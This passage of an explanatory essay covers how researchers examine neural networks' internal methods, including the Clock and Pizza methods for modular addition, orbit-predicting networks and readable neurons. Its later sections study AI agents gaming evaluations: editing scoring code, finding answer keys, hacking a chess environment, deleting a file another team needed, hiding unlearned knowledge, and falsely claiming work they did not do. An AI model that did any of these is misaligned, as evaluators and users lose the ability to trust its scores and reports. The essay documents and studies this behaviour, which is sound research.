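1. Turn each number into an angle, and store the angle as a cosine and a sine. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° (cosine −0.5, sine −0.866) and 6 becomes 180° (cosine −1, sine 0).
2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle with two identities from school trigonometry. The cosine is cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The sine is sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = 0.866 + 0 = 0.866.
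3. Score every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which equals cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c. For 2, which is at 60°, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. The neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.
4. Choose the answer with the highest score.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are about three degrees apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, against the right answer's 1. The network used five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, which prevented such near-ties. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

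Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing patterns from the network. It did no better than guessing when they removed the five patterns that correspond to these circles, but slightly better than before when they removed all the others of this kind. By examining the weights, they also found a change that could not be seen in the scores: the general method developed gradually while the network was still failing on new sums. The score jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers.

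Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the Clock method and found that networks could also use other methods. They trained similar networks on a clock with 59 numbers, varying how much each could use *attention*, the part of a language model's design that controls how strongly it weighs each input. Networks with little attention tended to use a method they called the Pizza method. It also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two being added. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies on the line from 7 through the centre to 1. The midpoints of 12 and 2 and of 11 and 3 lie on the same line, and all three pairs add up to 2 on the clock. The network therefore only has to find which pair of thin, opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint.

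This method cannot distinguish between the sums of pairs of numbers that sit opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the answers are 8 and 10. The network used six circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one were not opposite on another. With a single circle it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with all six it got 100%.

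Both methods work on new cases, which anyone can confirm by running all 3,481 sums. The Pizza method is simply not the one researchers expected. An observer could not tell the two kinds of network apart from their final answers alone, but could if they also saw the scores, because in a Pizza network the winning score depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

Many of the networks used neither method. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. These shares depend on which settings Zhong and colleagues tried. The researchers left the other methods largely unexplained, even though the task was only to add two numbers.

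### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and their methods seem less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues described a "bag of heuristics", a collection of many narrow rules that each make some answers more likely. One neuron in their study mainly favours the answers 5, 05 and 005. No single rule works out the sum, but the model can still answer correctly when the rules together give the right number the most support.

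Anthropic's researchers found something similar in 2025 when they traced how their model Claude added 36 and 59. One path through the network made a rough estimate, and another worked out the last digit. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rough estimate as "around 40 + around 50 is around 92". When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying. Models can therefore be wrong about their own methods, which is a reason for caution about the rules they state for coloured-grid puzzles.

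This method can turn a rough estimate into the exact answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and the one nearest to the estimate of 92 is 95. If the model simply picks the nearest number with the right last digit, it will be correct whenever its estimate is off by less than five. With a worse estimate, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten. A trace of one sum does not show how often that happens, so the 36 + 59 case is evidence that the process is unfamiliar, but not that it fails.

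A system that relies on narrow rules can also fail on questions very similar to ones it gets right. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a 2020 model, how many things someone has if they own three pencils, two pens and four erasers. It correctly answered nine in all three attempts, but when the items were three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten all three times. The researchers take this as a sign that the model used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 got both questions right, but they point out that the answers alone are not enough to tell whether it had learned one general way to count or just more separate procedures.

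### A network that predicted orbits

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that is proportional to m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. His law also applies to problems unrelated to predicting orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also have learned Newton's law.

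Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

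Vafa and colleagues then tested the network on a new task. They reasoned that people who know Newton's law need only a little information to work out the forces in a new situation, and that a network that had learned the law should also need only a little. So they *fine-tuned* the network (trained it a little further) to output the force on a planet instead of the planet's next position. For our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly.

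Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated solar systems and fed the network's predictions to a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Across five samples, the program found five different laws of gravity. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The program recovered Newton's law from all five samples when they ran it on a simple comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the errors did not come from the search.

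A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so no model could calculate the force on it from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the network's extra training. The comparison model still had an easier task because it received the masses directly. But in the test on our own solar system, they removed the effect of mass by rescaling the forces for each planet, and the network still did badly.

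A broader test suggested the same thing. Vafa and colleagues invented 100 small tasks whose answers depended on the masses, positions and velocities, and fine-tuned the network on each. The network often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for nearly identical ones. The researchers also had three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, predict forces in a handful of solar systems. The results were mostly poor, though the prompt did not say that the numbers to predict were forces.

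The five formulas describe the network's predictions after further training. Vafa and colleagues chose not to derive them from its weights, partly because an account of a network's internals may not match what it does with new data. The study is therefore better evidence about what the network could learn next than about how it had predicted the orbits. The network succeeded on new orbits but failed on a new question about orbits, so whether it "generalised" depends on which of these is meant.

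Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why this happens. Networks trained on lists of moves chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often put pieces in the wrong places, but the mistaken board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks seemed to have retained little about the board beyond what they needed to choose legal moves. Those that kept better track of the board also did better on new questions about it, such as which player had more pieces, although the comparison covered only five types of network.

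### Kepler's method and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the failure partly on the form of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and treated every step as a separate symbol, like a word, so the network had to learn which symbols were next to each other. Liu and colleagues examined its weights and found that it had learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network needs accurate positions to calculate a planet's distance from the sun, which Newton's law requires.

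They trained their own networks on coordinates given as ordinary numbers and examined the networks with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to recover a quantity, such as the force on a planet, from a network's activations. A fit of 1 means the probe recovers the quantity perfectly.

| Past positions available | Fit for force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
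| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the network given two positions Newtonian and the one given 100 Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. A physicist might still think its approach shallower.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. They got the network to use forces by restricting it to two positions, having realised that Newton's laws need no more. In Chollet's terms, this restriction is a prior supplied by the developers. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it, and a fit of 0.9 for force hardly means that the information was missing.

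This makes it harder to call the whole network "nonsensical", the word Vafa and colleagues use for the five formulas. The formulas are nonsense as laws of gravity, but a network that predicts orbits by fitting ellipses is using a sensible method that isn't Newtonian physics. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only compare a network with a theory the researcher has chosen in advance. It can show that a network has not learned Newton's theory, but not what the network has learned instead.

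### The same skull drawn in two ways

Kumar and colleagues found a case in which two networks agree on every possible input. On the website Picbreeder, people used to breed pictures by choosing a favourite out of 15 and letting the site produce variations on it. A small network drew each picture by computing the colour of every point from its coordinates. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to draw a picture identical to one of these, a skull, using the same layout as the original network but random starting weights.

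Because the input is just a position, Kumar and colleagues could also show each neuron's activations as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network combined irregular shapes into a skull, and symmetry appeared only in the last layer. They call this a *fractured entangled representation*, in which one idea is split across several places and mixed with others.

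Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas every such change in the trained network distorted the picture in a meaningless way.

The trained network faces no new cases to fail on, because the picture specifies the right output for every point. Like Block's lookup-table machine, it always answers correctly but uses a process that people may object to. Unlike that machine, it is small enough to build. Kumar and colleagues argue that tangled internals make it harder to learn new things, such as how to draw a different face. They suspect that large models have the same problem, but their evidence is mostly odd failures, such as GPT-3's mistakes with poultry. The comparison with the original skull is also slightly unfair, because people bred that skull through many generations of small random changes, keeping the results they liked. That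 history may explain some of its graceful behaviour under small changes.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim about learning more directly. It trained a helper network to compress the activations of a main network, and rewarded the main network for activations that were easy to compress. On division modulo 97, the main network typically reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps as an ordinary network. This is good evidence that more regular internals can speed up learning, at least on a small task. But the ordinary network eventually reached the same accuracy, so a test at the end of training would not have revealed any difference.

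### When several explanations fit

All this assumes that researchers can tell which process a network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the team to list every candidate explanation. An explanation in this field usually identifies a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces the behaviour, and describes what it computes. The team found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network.

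Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two statements is true. It might check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it might check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is. Both methods give the same answer in all four possible cases, so someone who only wants correct answers need not care which one the network uses.

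Ambiguity matters when the explanations agree on the cases researchers examined but differ on others. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a hypothetical example in which a translator into Spanish has to choose a masculine or feminine word for "doctor". Suppose that one neuron makes the masculine word more likely, and that in the training text all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. If the neuron responds to doctors, the translations are biased; if it responds to men, they may not be. To find out which, researchers must test sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not. The network that sorted stars from moons by their location posed the same problem, so an explanation of a shortcut can also fit the cases studied and fail on others.

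Lee and colleagues describe a real case of this. Researchers had used text formatted as a chat to identify a feature in a language model that was linked to refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Even the boundaries of a circuit can be unclear. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuit for a task should involve mostly the same parts from one example to the next and be specific to that task. Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples but overlapped heavily between tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied too much between examples.

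Explanations are also incomplete. Nanda and colleagues' formula accounted for 95% of the variation in their tiny network's scores, but nobody has a comparably complete explanation of a whole language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that studying features one at a time misses the interactions that many behaviours depend on. Even if researchers find a sound rule in one part of a model, a shortcut in another part may still decide some of its answers.

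Finally, someone must decide which processes are acceptable. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes that a benchmark fails if a system without the target mechanism can pass it. If the Clock is the target, even a test of every possible clock sum fails, because Pizza networks pass it too. That seems too strict for someone who only wants correct sums, and Millière and Rathkopf's view that any sufficiently general process is acceptable suits this case better. The stricter standard makes more sense when people want to use the mechanism for another task, as Vafa and colleagues did when they asked a model to predict forces.

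### Readable neurons

Researchers had long thought most individual neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be interpreted. The best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to separate the concepts.

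In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. On the new account, the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata also argued that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

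More technical work followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that people can briefly describe a neuron's role and use it to predict when the neuron will fire. They also found that a model needs few of its neurons at any one time. Keeping only the strongest 8% or so in the main part of one model raised its prediction error by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

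Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme also came to think that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

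*Media Monitor* quotes the Stanford researcher Chris Potts as calling Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Even if Cammarata is right, readable neurons would not be enough to tell a sound ability from a collection of shortcuts. The neurons in the bag of heuristics were readable, which is how Nikankin and colleagues could classify them. A lookup table is even more readable, since each entry has exactly one job. Judging an ability requires knowing how the parts combine and what happens in cases that none of them covers. Sheppard and colleagues make the related complaint that interpretability researchers mostly describe what is inside a network and seldom ask whether it is any good. But readable neurons should make such questions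 easier to investigate, because researchers could study the network directly instead of a second network that only approximates it.

### Checking a test from the inside

Lee and colleagues want interpretability to become a form of evaluation. They say this requires its claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and to predict what a model will do. They think many current explanations do not meet these standards.

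Knowing that a network uses the Pizza method makes it possible to predict its errors. Because the method relies on midpoints, the network should have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. When Zhong and colleagues left such a network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for pairs a certain distance apart, while a Clock network showed no such pattern. A similar test could check the account of how Claude adds 36 and 59, which suggests that when Claude gets a sum wrong, the last digit should usually be right. An examiner who had seen only correct answers would have no reason to look for either pattern.

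Looking inside models can also help with tests that people have used for years. In one common task, a model reads two sentences and says whether one follows from the other. Researchers experimented with the inputs and discovered that models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the sentences, which cannot be the intended method. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability could find such shortcuts without anyone suspecting them first. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) moves in this direction by auditing a benchmark on recognising what drones are about to do. It treats what a model encodes, what a probe can decode and what the model uses as separate questions, and warns that choices in setting up an audit can produce the audit's conclusions.

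Shone and Dunlap's study of low scores is perhaps the most useful example so far. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge and then test it, in this case on cybersecurity. A low score suggests that the knowledge is gone. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of such models with those of the originals and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods that generalised best seemed to work like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs switch on. The models apparently kept the competence, even though the test measured their performance accurately.

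They could do this because the models' weights were public. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such techniques work on models whose designs are secret. Anyone with access to one of those models can run a benchmark on it, but a buyer or regulator who wants to know what is inside has to rely on the developer's account or negotiate access to the weights.

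## Systems observed exploiting the scoring

The shortcuts described so far were mostly rules for answering questions. A system that can run programs or search the web can also raise its score by exploiting the scoring, for instance by changing the program that marks its work or finding the answer key. Evaluators often call this kind of reward hacking "cheating", which describes what the system does and need not imply guilt.

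Researchers don't always separate reward hacking from shortcut learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals as an example of reward hacking. The detector did get a high score by unintended means, but it did so by giving the right answer for most scans, without interfering with the scoring.

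Examiners can tell these faults apart by changing the test in two ways. If they change only the scans, using ones from new hospitals, the detector fails but a system that alters its own marks still gets full marks. If they keep the original scans and make the marking tamper-proof, the detector still does well but the other system fails. Some cases fall in between. A program that stores the expected answers to published tests doesn't tamper with the marking, but it is useless outside those tests, and evaluators usually call it a hack.

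Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that reward hacking appears in leading models without overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely). New questions are the usual remedy for overfitting, so they may not help against reward hacking.

### Why training rewards hacks

Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning* on tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming problems that come with tests. The model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score highly more likely. The mark doesn't record how an attempt passed, so training reinforces honest solutions, shortcuts and hacks equally if they all pass.

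An example with invented numbers shows how quickly rewarding hacks can make them more common. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task succeed 10% of the time, a hack always succeeds, and the model hacks in 2% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 98 honest ones and 20 hacks earn reward, so hacks make up 17% of the rewarded attempts. If the model then hacks at that rate, and the process repeats, hacks make up 67% of the rewarded attempts in the second round and 95% in the third. On an easy task, where honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the share is still below 3% after three rounds. Real training changes a model more gradually and also improves its honest attempts, but hacking should still be more common on hard tasks.

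On some tasks, a model can earn reward only by exploiting the scoring. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* mentions an OpenAI audit of part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for something the problem description did not specify. A model trained on such tasks could earn reward by finding out what the tests checked, and might earn none by following the description.

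Rogero reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research told OpenAI's model o3 what people wanted and what the grader would reward, and found that it increasingly favoured the grader as training went on. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to take shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took them, while one DeepSeek model did so 13.9% of the time. According to Rogero, Thaman also found that models that behaved well on standard tasks could start hacking on harder versions.

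EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was harder than expected to produce reward hacking deliberately. The researchers used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, and suspected that the Qwen 3 models they trained did not generalise a tendency to hack from one problem to another. Rewarding hacks has no effect if the model never tries one, and it has little effect on other problems if the model doesn't generalise what it learns.

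### METR's findings on OpenAI's o3

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave models software and AI research tasks and found them modifying the scoring code or gaining access to answers that the scorer used (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). On HCAST, a collection of software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

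METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how often o3 hacked elsewhere. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) likewise treats METR's cases as examples from particular tasks, not as estimates of how common hacking is.

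Older systems may have exploited their scoring because they lacked any understanding of what their designers wanted. For example, the system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what a race was for. METR doubts that this explains o3's hacks. After o3 had planned one hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes.

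METR also tried changing the instructions on a task where o3 planned to hack in 80% of runs. The rate stayed at 80% when o3 was asked not to cheat, and was 95% when it was asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs per wording, the increase is three runs and could easily be chance, but neither instruction stopped the hacking.

People who took METR's tests had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who had hacked in a similar way. The comparison slightly favours people, because they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

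A model receives no reward during an evaluation. METR's explanation is that models learned to cheat for reward in training and then did the same on tests that resembled training.

### Tests that an honest program cannot pass

Finding hacks in ordinary tests usually means examining individual runs. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made this unnecessary by altering coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test would pass only if the function classified 7 as not prime. The "one-off" versions changed the expected result of one test, while the "conflicting" versions added a test that contradicted an existing one. The researchers told models to follow the instructions when a test contradicted them, to stop and report any flawed test, and not to change the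 tests. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on the one-off versions of SWE-bench tasks, which involve repairs across several files, and 54% of the time on the conflicting versions. On the one-off versions of LiveCodeBench's shorter programming problems, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

On the conflicting versions of LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose wording of the instructions to 1% with the strictest. However, the loosest wording asked the model both to follow the specification and to pass every test, which is impossible when the two conflict, so a pass under that wording is poor evidence of cheating. The SWE-bench figures are more convincing because they came from the strict wording.

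Zhong and colleagues also let models stop and ask for human help. This reduced the rate at which GPT-5 exploited the scoring on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The models may therefore have exploited the scoring partly because they had no convenient way to give up.

These rates show what a model does when it cannot pass honestly, which is also the case when a task is too hard for it. They don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, where a model can pass honestly.

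### The BrowseComp investigation

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answers. Rogero, summarising the investigation, reports two successful attempts and 16 failed ones, in separate runs.

This differs from contamination because the answers need not have been in the training data. A developer who had removed every BrowseComp question from that data could still have got a misleading score. It also means examiners can't rely, as they usually do, on a test-taker seeing only the question and not knowing where the answer key is.

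BrowseComp is an awkward example of cheating because finding the answer key takes impressive research. But that skill does not help someone who wants a model to find facts nobody has collected yet, because those questions have no answer key.

Rogero describes a similar problem with SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful repairs, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Professional programmers also look up known solutions, generally with their employers' approval. Retrieval is a problem only if readers take the score as a measure of the ability to devise new solutions.

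### How common cheating is now

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less often than most of their rivals in a test that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. The test, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, gives the share of runs in which an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two companies made the seven models with the lowest rates, out of 20 tested.

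| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little, but chance cannot explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Gray Swan's definition is also broad, covering crossing boundaries as well as fooling the scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

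Different tests earlier in 2026 produced higher figures. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found attempts to cheat in 12.6% of runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% of runs by Claude Mythos Preview. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Previous audits of the same benchmark had found far less cheating, with one study finding it in 3.4% of successful runs, so the measured rate depends a great deal on which models evaluators test and how hard they look.

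A low cheating rate can also depend on what the model can tell about the test. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it, but in only 7% with an added line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two tied in Gray Swan's test. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a low rate on a recognisable test may not hold elsewhere.

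Most tests also involve one agent at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, experimented with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's submission. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, the rate was 94%. In large networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing agents separately and multiplying the cheating rate by team size could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how many agents in a team will cheat.

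### Whether a successful hack counts as intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's formula the goal is the reward, so an agent that gets its reward by interfering with the scoring has succeeded. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they cannot beat. o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs. It won some games that way and none by playing chess. A measure based only on results would rank it above a strong human player who played fairly and lost every game.

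One response is to record the hack separately, as evidence of a different ability from the one being tested, and treat the chess result as missing. o3 showed some skill with computers but none at beating Stockfish. This approach is reasonable for a single run, but hacks are unlikely to be spread evenly across runs. If a model hacks mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes tasks it would have failed and makes it look more capable than it is.

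A defender of a purely behavioural definition can say instead that the evaluators misdescribed the goal. They wanted a win by legal moves but rewarded a file that recorded a win. In the formula's notation, they put the agent in an environment μ that rewards the recorded result, when they meant μ*, which rewards the real one. An agent that leaves the scoring alone gets the same reward in both, while one that successfully tampers with it gets 1 in μ and 0 in μ*. On this view, the evaluators should score the run by μ*, which makes it a failure, and fix the test.

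It may be impossible to write μ* down. If the evaluators had had a program that recognised honest success in every case, they would have used it as the scorer. Without one, a person has to decide what they meant, so the measure is no longer free of judgement calls. One could also object that the goal was clear. o3 could classify its own plan as contrary to the user's intention, so the instructions had conveyed the goal and only the scoring was wrong. On a strict reading of Legg and Hutter, however, instructions are just something the agent observes, and only the reward sets the goal.

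Others will conclude that the definition is too permissive, and that intelligence means success by acceptable means. On this view, which Block would presumably share, a pass earns no credit until someone has checked how the system achieved it, even if nobody suspects a shortcut. But it is hard to say which means are acceptable without referring to the purpose of the task. Someone who wants to practise finishing a won game may change the position on the board before starting, but the same change during a tournament is cheating. No list of forbidden actions covers both cases, so a rule about means needs the same account of what people wanted as μ* does.

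For most tests, correcting the goal seems the best of these responses, because it explains what went wrong without requiring a new theory of intelligence. The hack is still evidence of an ability, which for some purposes is the important one. For example, someone assessing whether a system could break out of a restricted environment should give it some credit for doing so.

The choice can change a score enormously. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol by its *time horizon*, roughly the length of task, measured by how long people take over it, at which a model succeeds half the time. The same set of runs gave three estimates:

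| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied partly on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

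### How evaluators correct scores

NIST, the US government's standards institute, says that scoring must reflect the evaluator's intent and be hard for the model to game. When it doesn't meet these requirements, evaluators have to correct the scores afterwards, and most start by reading *transcripts*, the records of what a model wrote and did.

There are too many transcripts for people to read, so METR used two filters in 2025. One picked out suspiciously high scores, and the other was a model that looked for cheating. On one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score filter found three hacks and the model found four. Two of these were the same, so METR found five in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and if the filters worked independently, their method gives a total of about 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 hacks. The numbers are tiny, and the filters probably tend to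 miss the same subtle hacks, so the true total could easily be higher.

Model judges catch cheating more often in short programs than in large ones. In ImpossibleBench, where every pass is a known cheat, they caught 86% to 89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, called a model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases, but their test problems also came from LiveCodeBench.

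A model's account of its work is a poor substitute for the transcript. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it did not tell the user. peralice nearly dismissed some correct accusations against Fable 5.2 as bugs in the grader, because the model's description of its solution was convincing even though it did not match the code.

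*Hidden checks* are extra tests that the model cannot see. They are the closest to a behavioural approach, since they only check whether the program works on more cases. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks, presumably because they lost useful feedback. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added very little to what a judge could detect. Models can also sometimes get at the tests, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting information about a hidden test suite. Finding out how a customer will judge a product is normally good practice, so calling this a breach is already a judgement about how the model worked.

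*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants hacks in its tasks, and a computer can detect when a model uses one. This removes the need for a judge, but only for the planted hacks, and somebody has to decide beforehand that using them is illegitimate.

Once evaluators have identified the hacks, counting them as failures is simple and gives developers a reason to prevent them, but it assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly. In Kouremetis's baseline runs, models passed 41.5% of the time and passed without cheating 26.1% of the time. Their true ability therefore lies between 26.1%, if none of the cheated passes would have succeeded honestly, and 41.5%, if all of them would have. Leaving out the cheated passes gives 26.1 / 84.6, or about 31%. Evaluators could narrow the range by forbidding cheating and running the tasks again, but even under the harshest instructions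 Kouremetis tried, eight of the 22 models produced passes by cheating.

Any such count also depends on what evaluators classify as reward hacking. In one METR task, models often tried to read answers that they wrongly assumed were available. METR counted this as reward hacking, but acknowledged that it may not be cheating, since the answers didn't exist. It excluded another task, in which models kept using operations that the instructions prohibited, because it could not tell whether they meant to raise the score or had forgotten the rule.

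## Whether scores agree with each other and with work outside the test

Reading transcripts and tracing circuits takes a lot of work for each model. Scores are much easier to collect, and a large table of them can be evidence about the tests as well as the models. If two tests both measure reasoning, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. It should also do well at work that needs reasoning.

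### Three checks on a test

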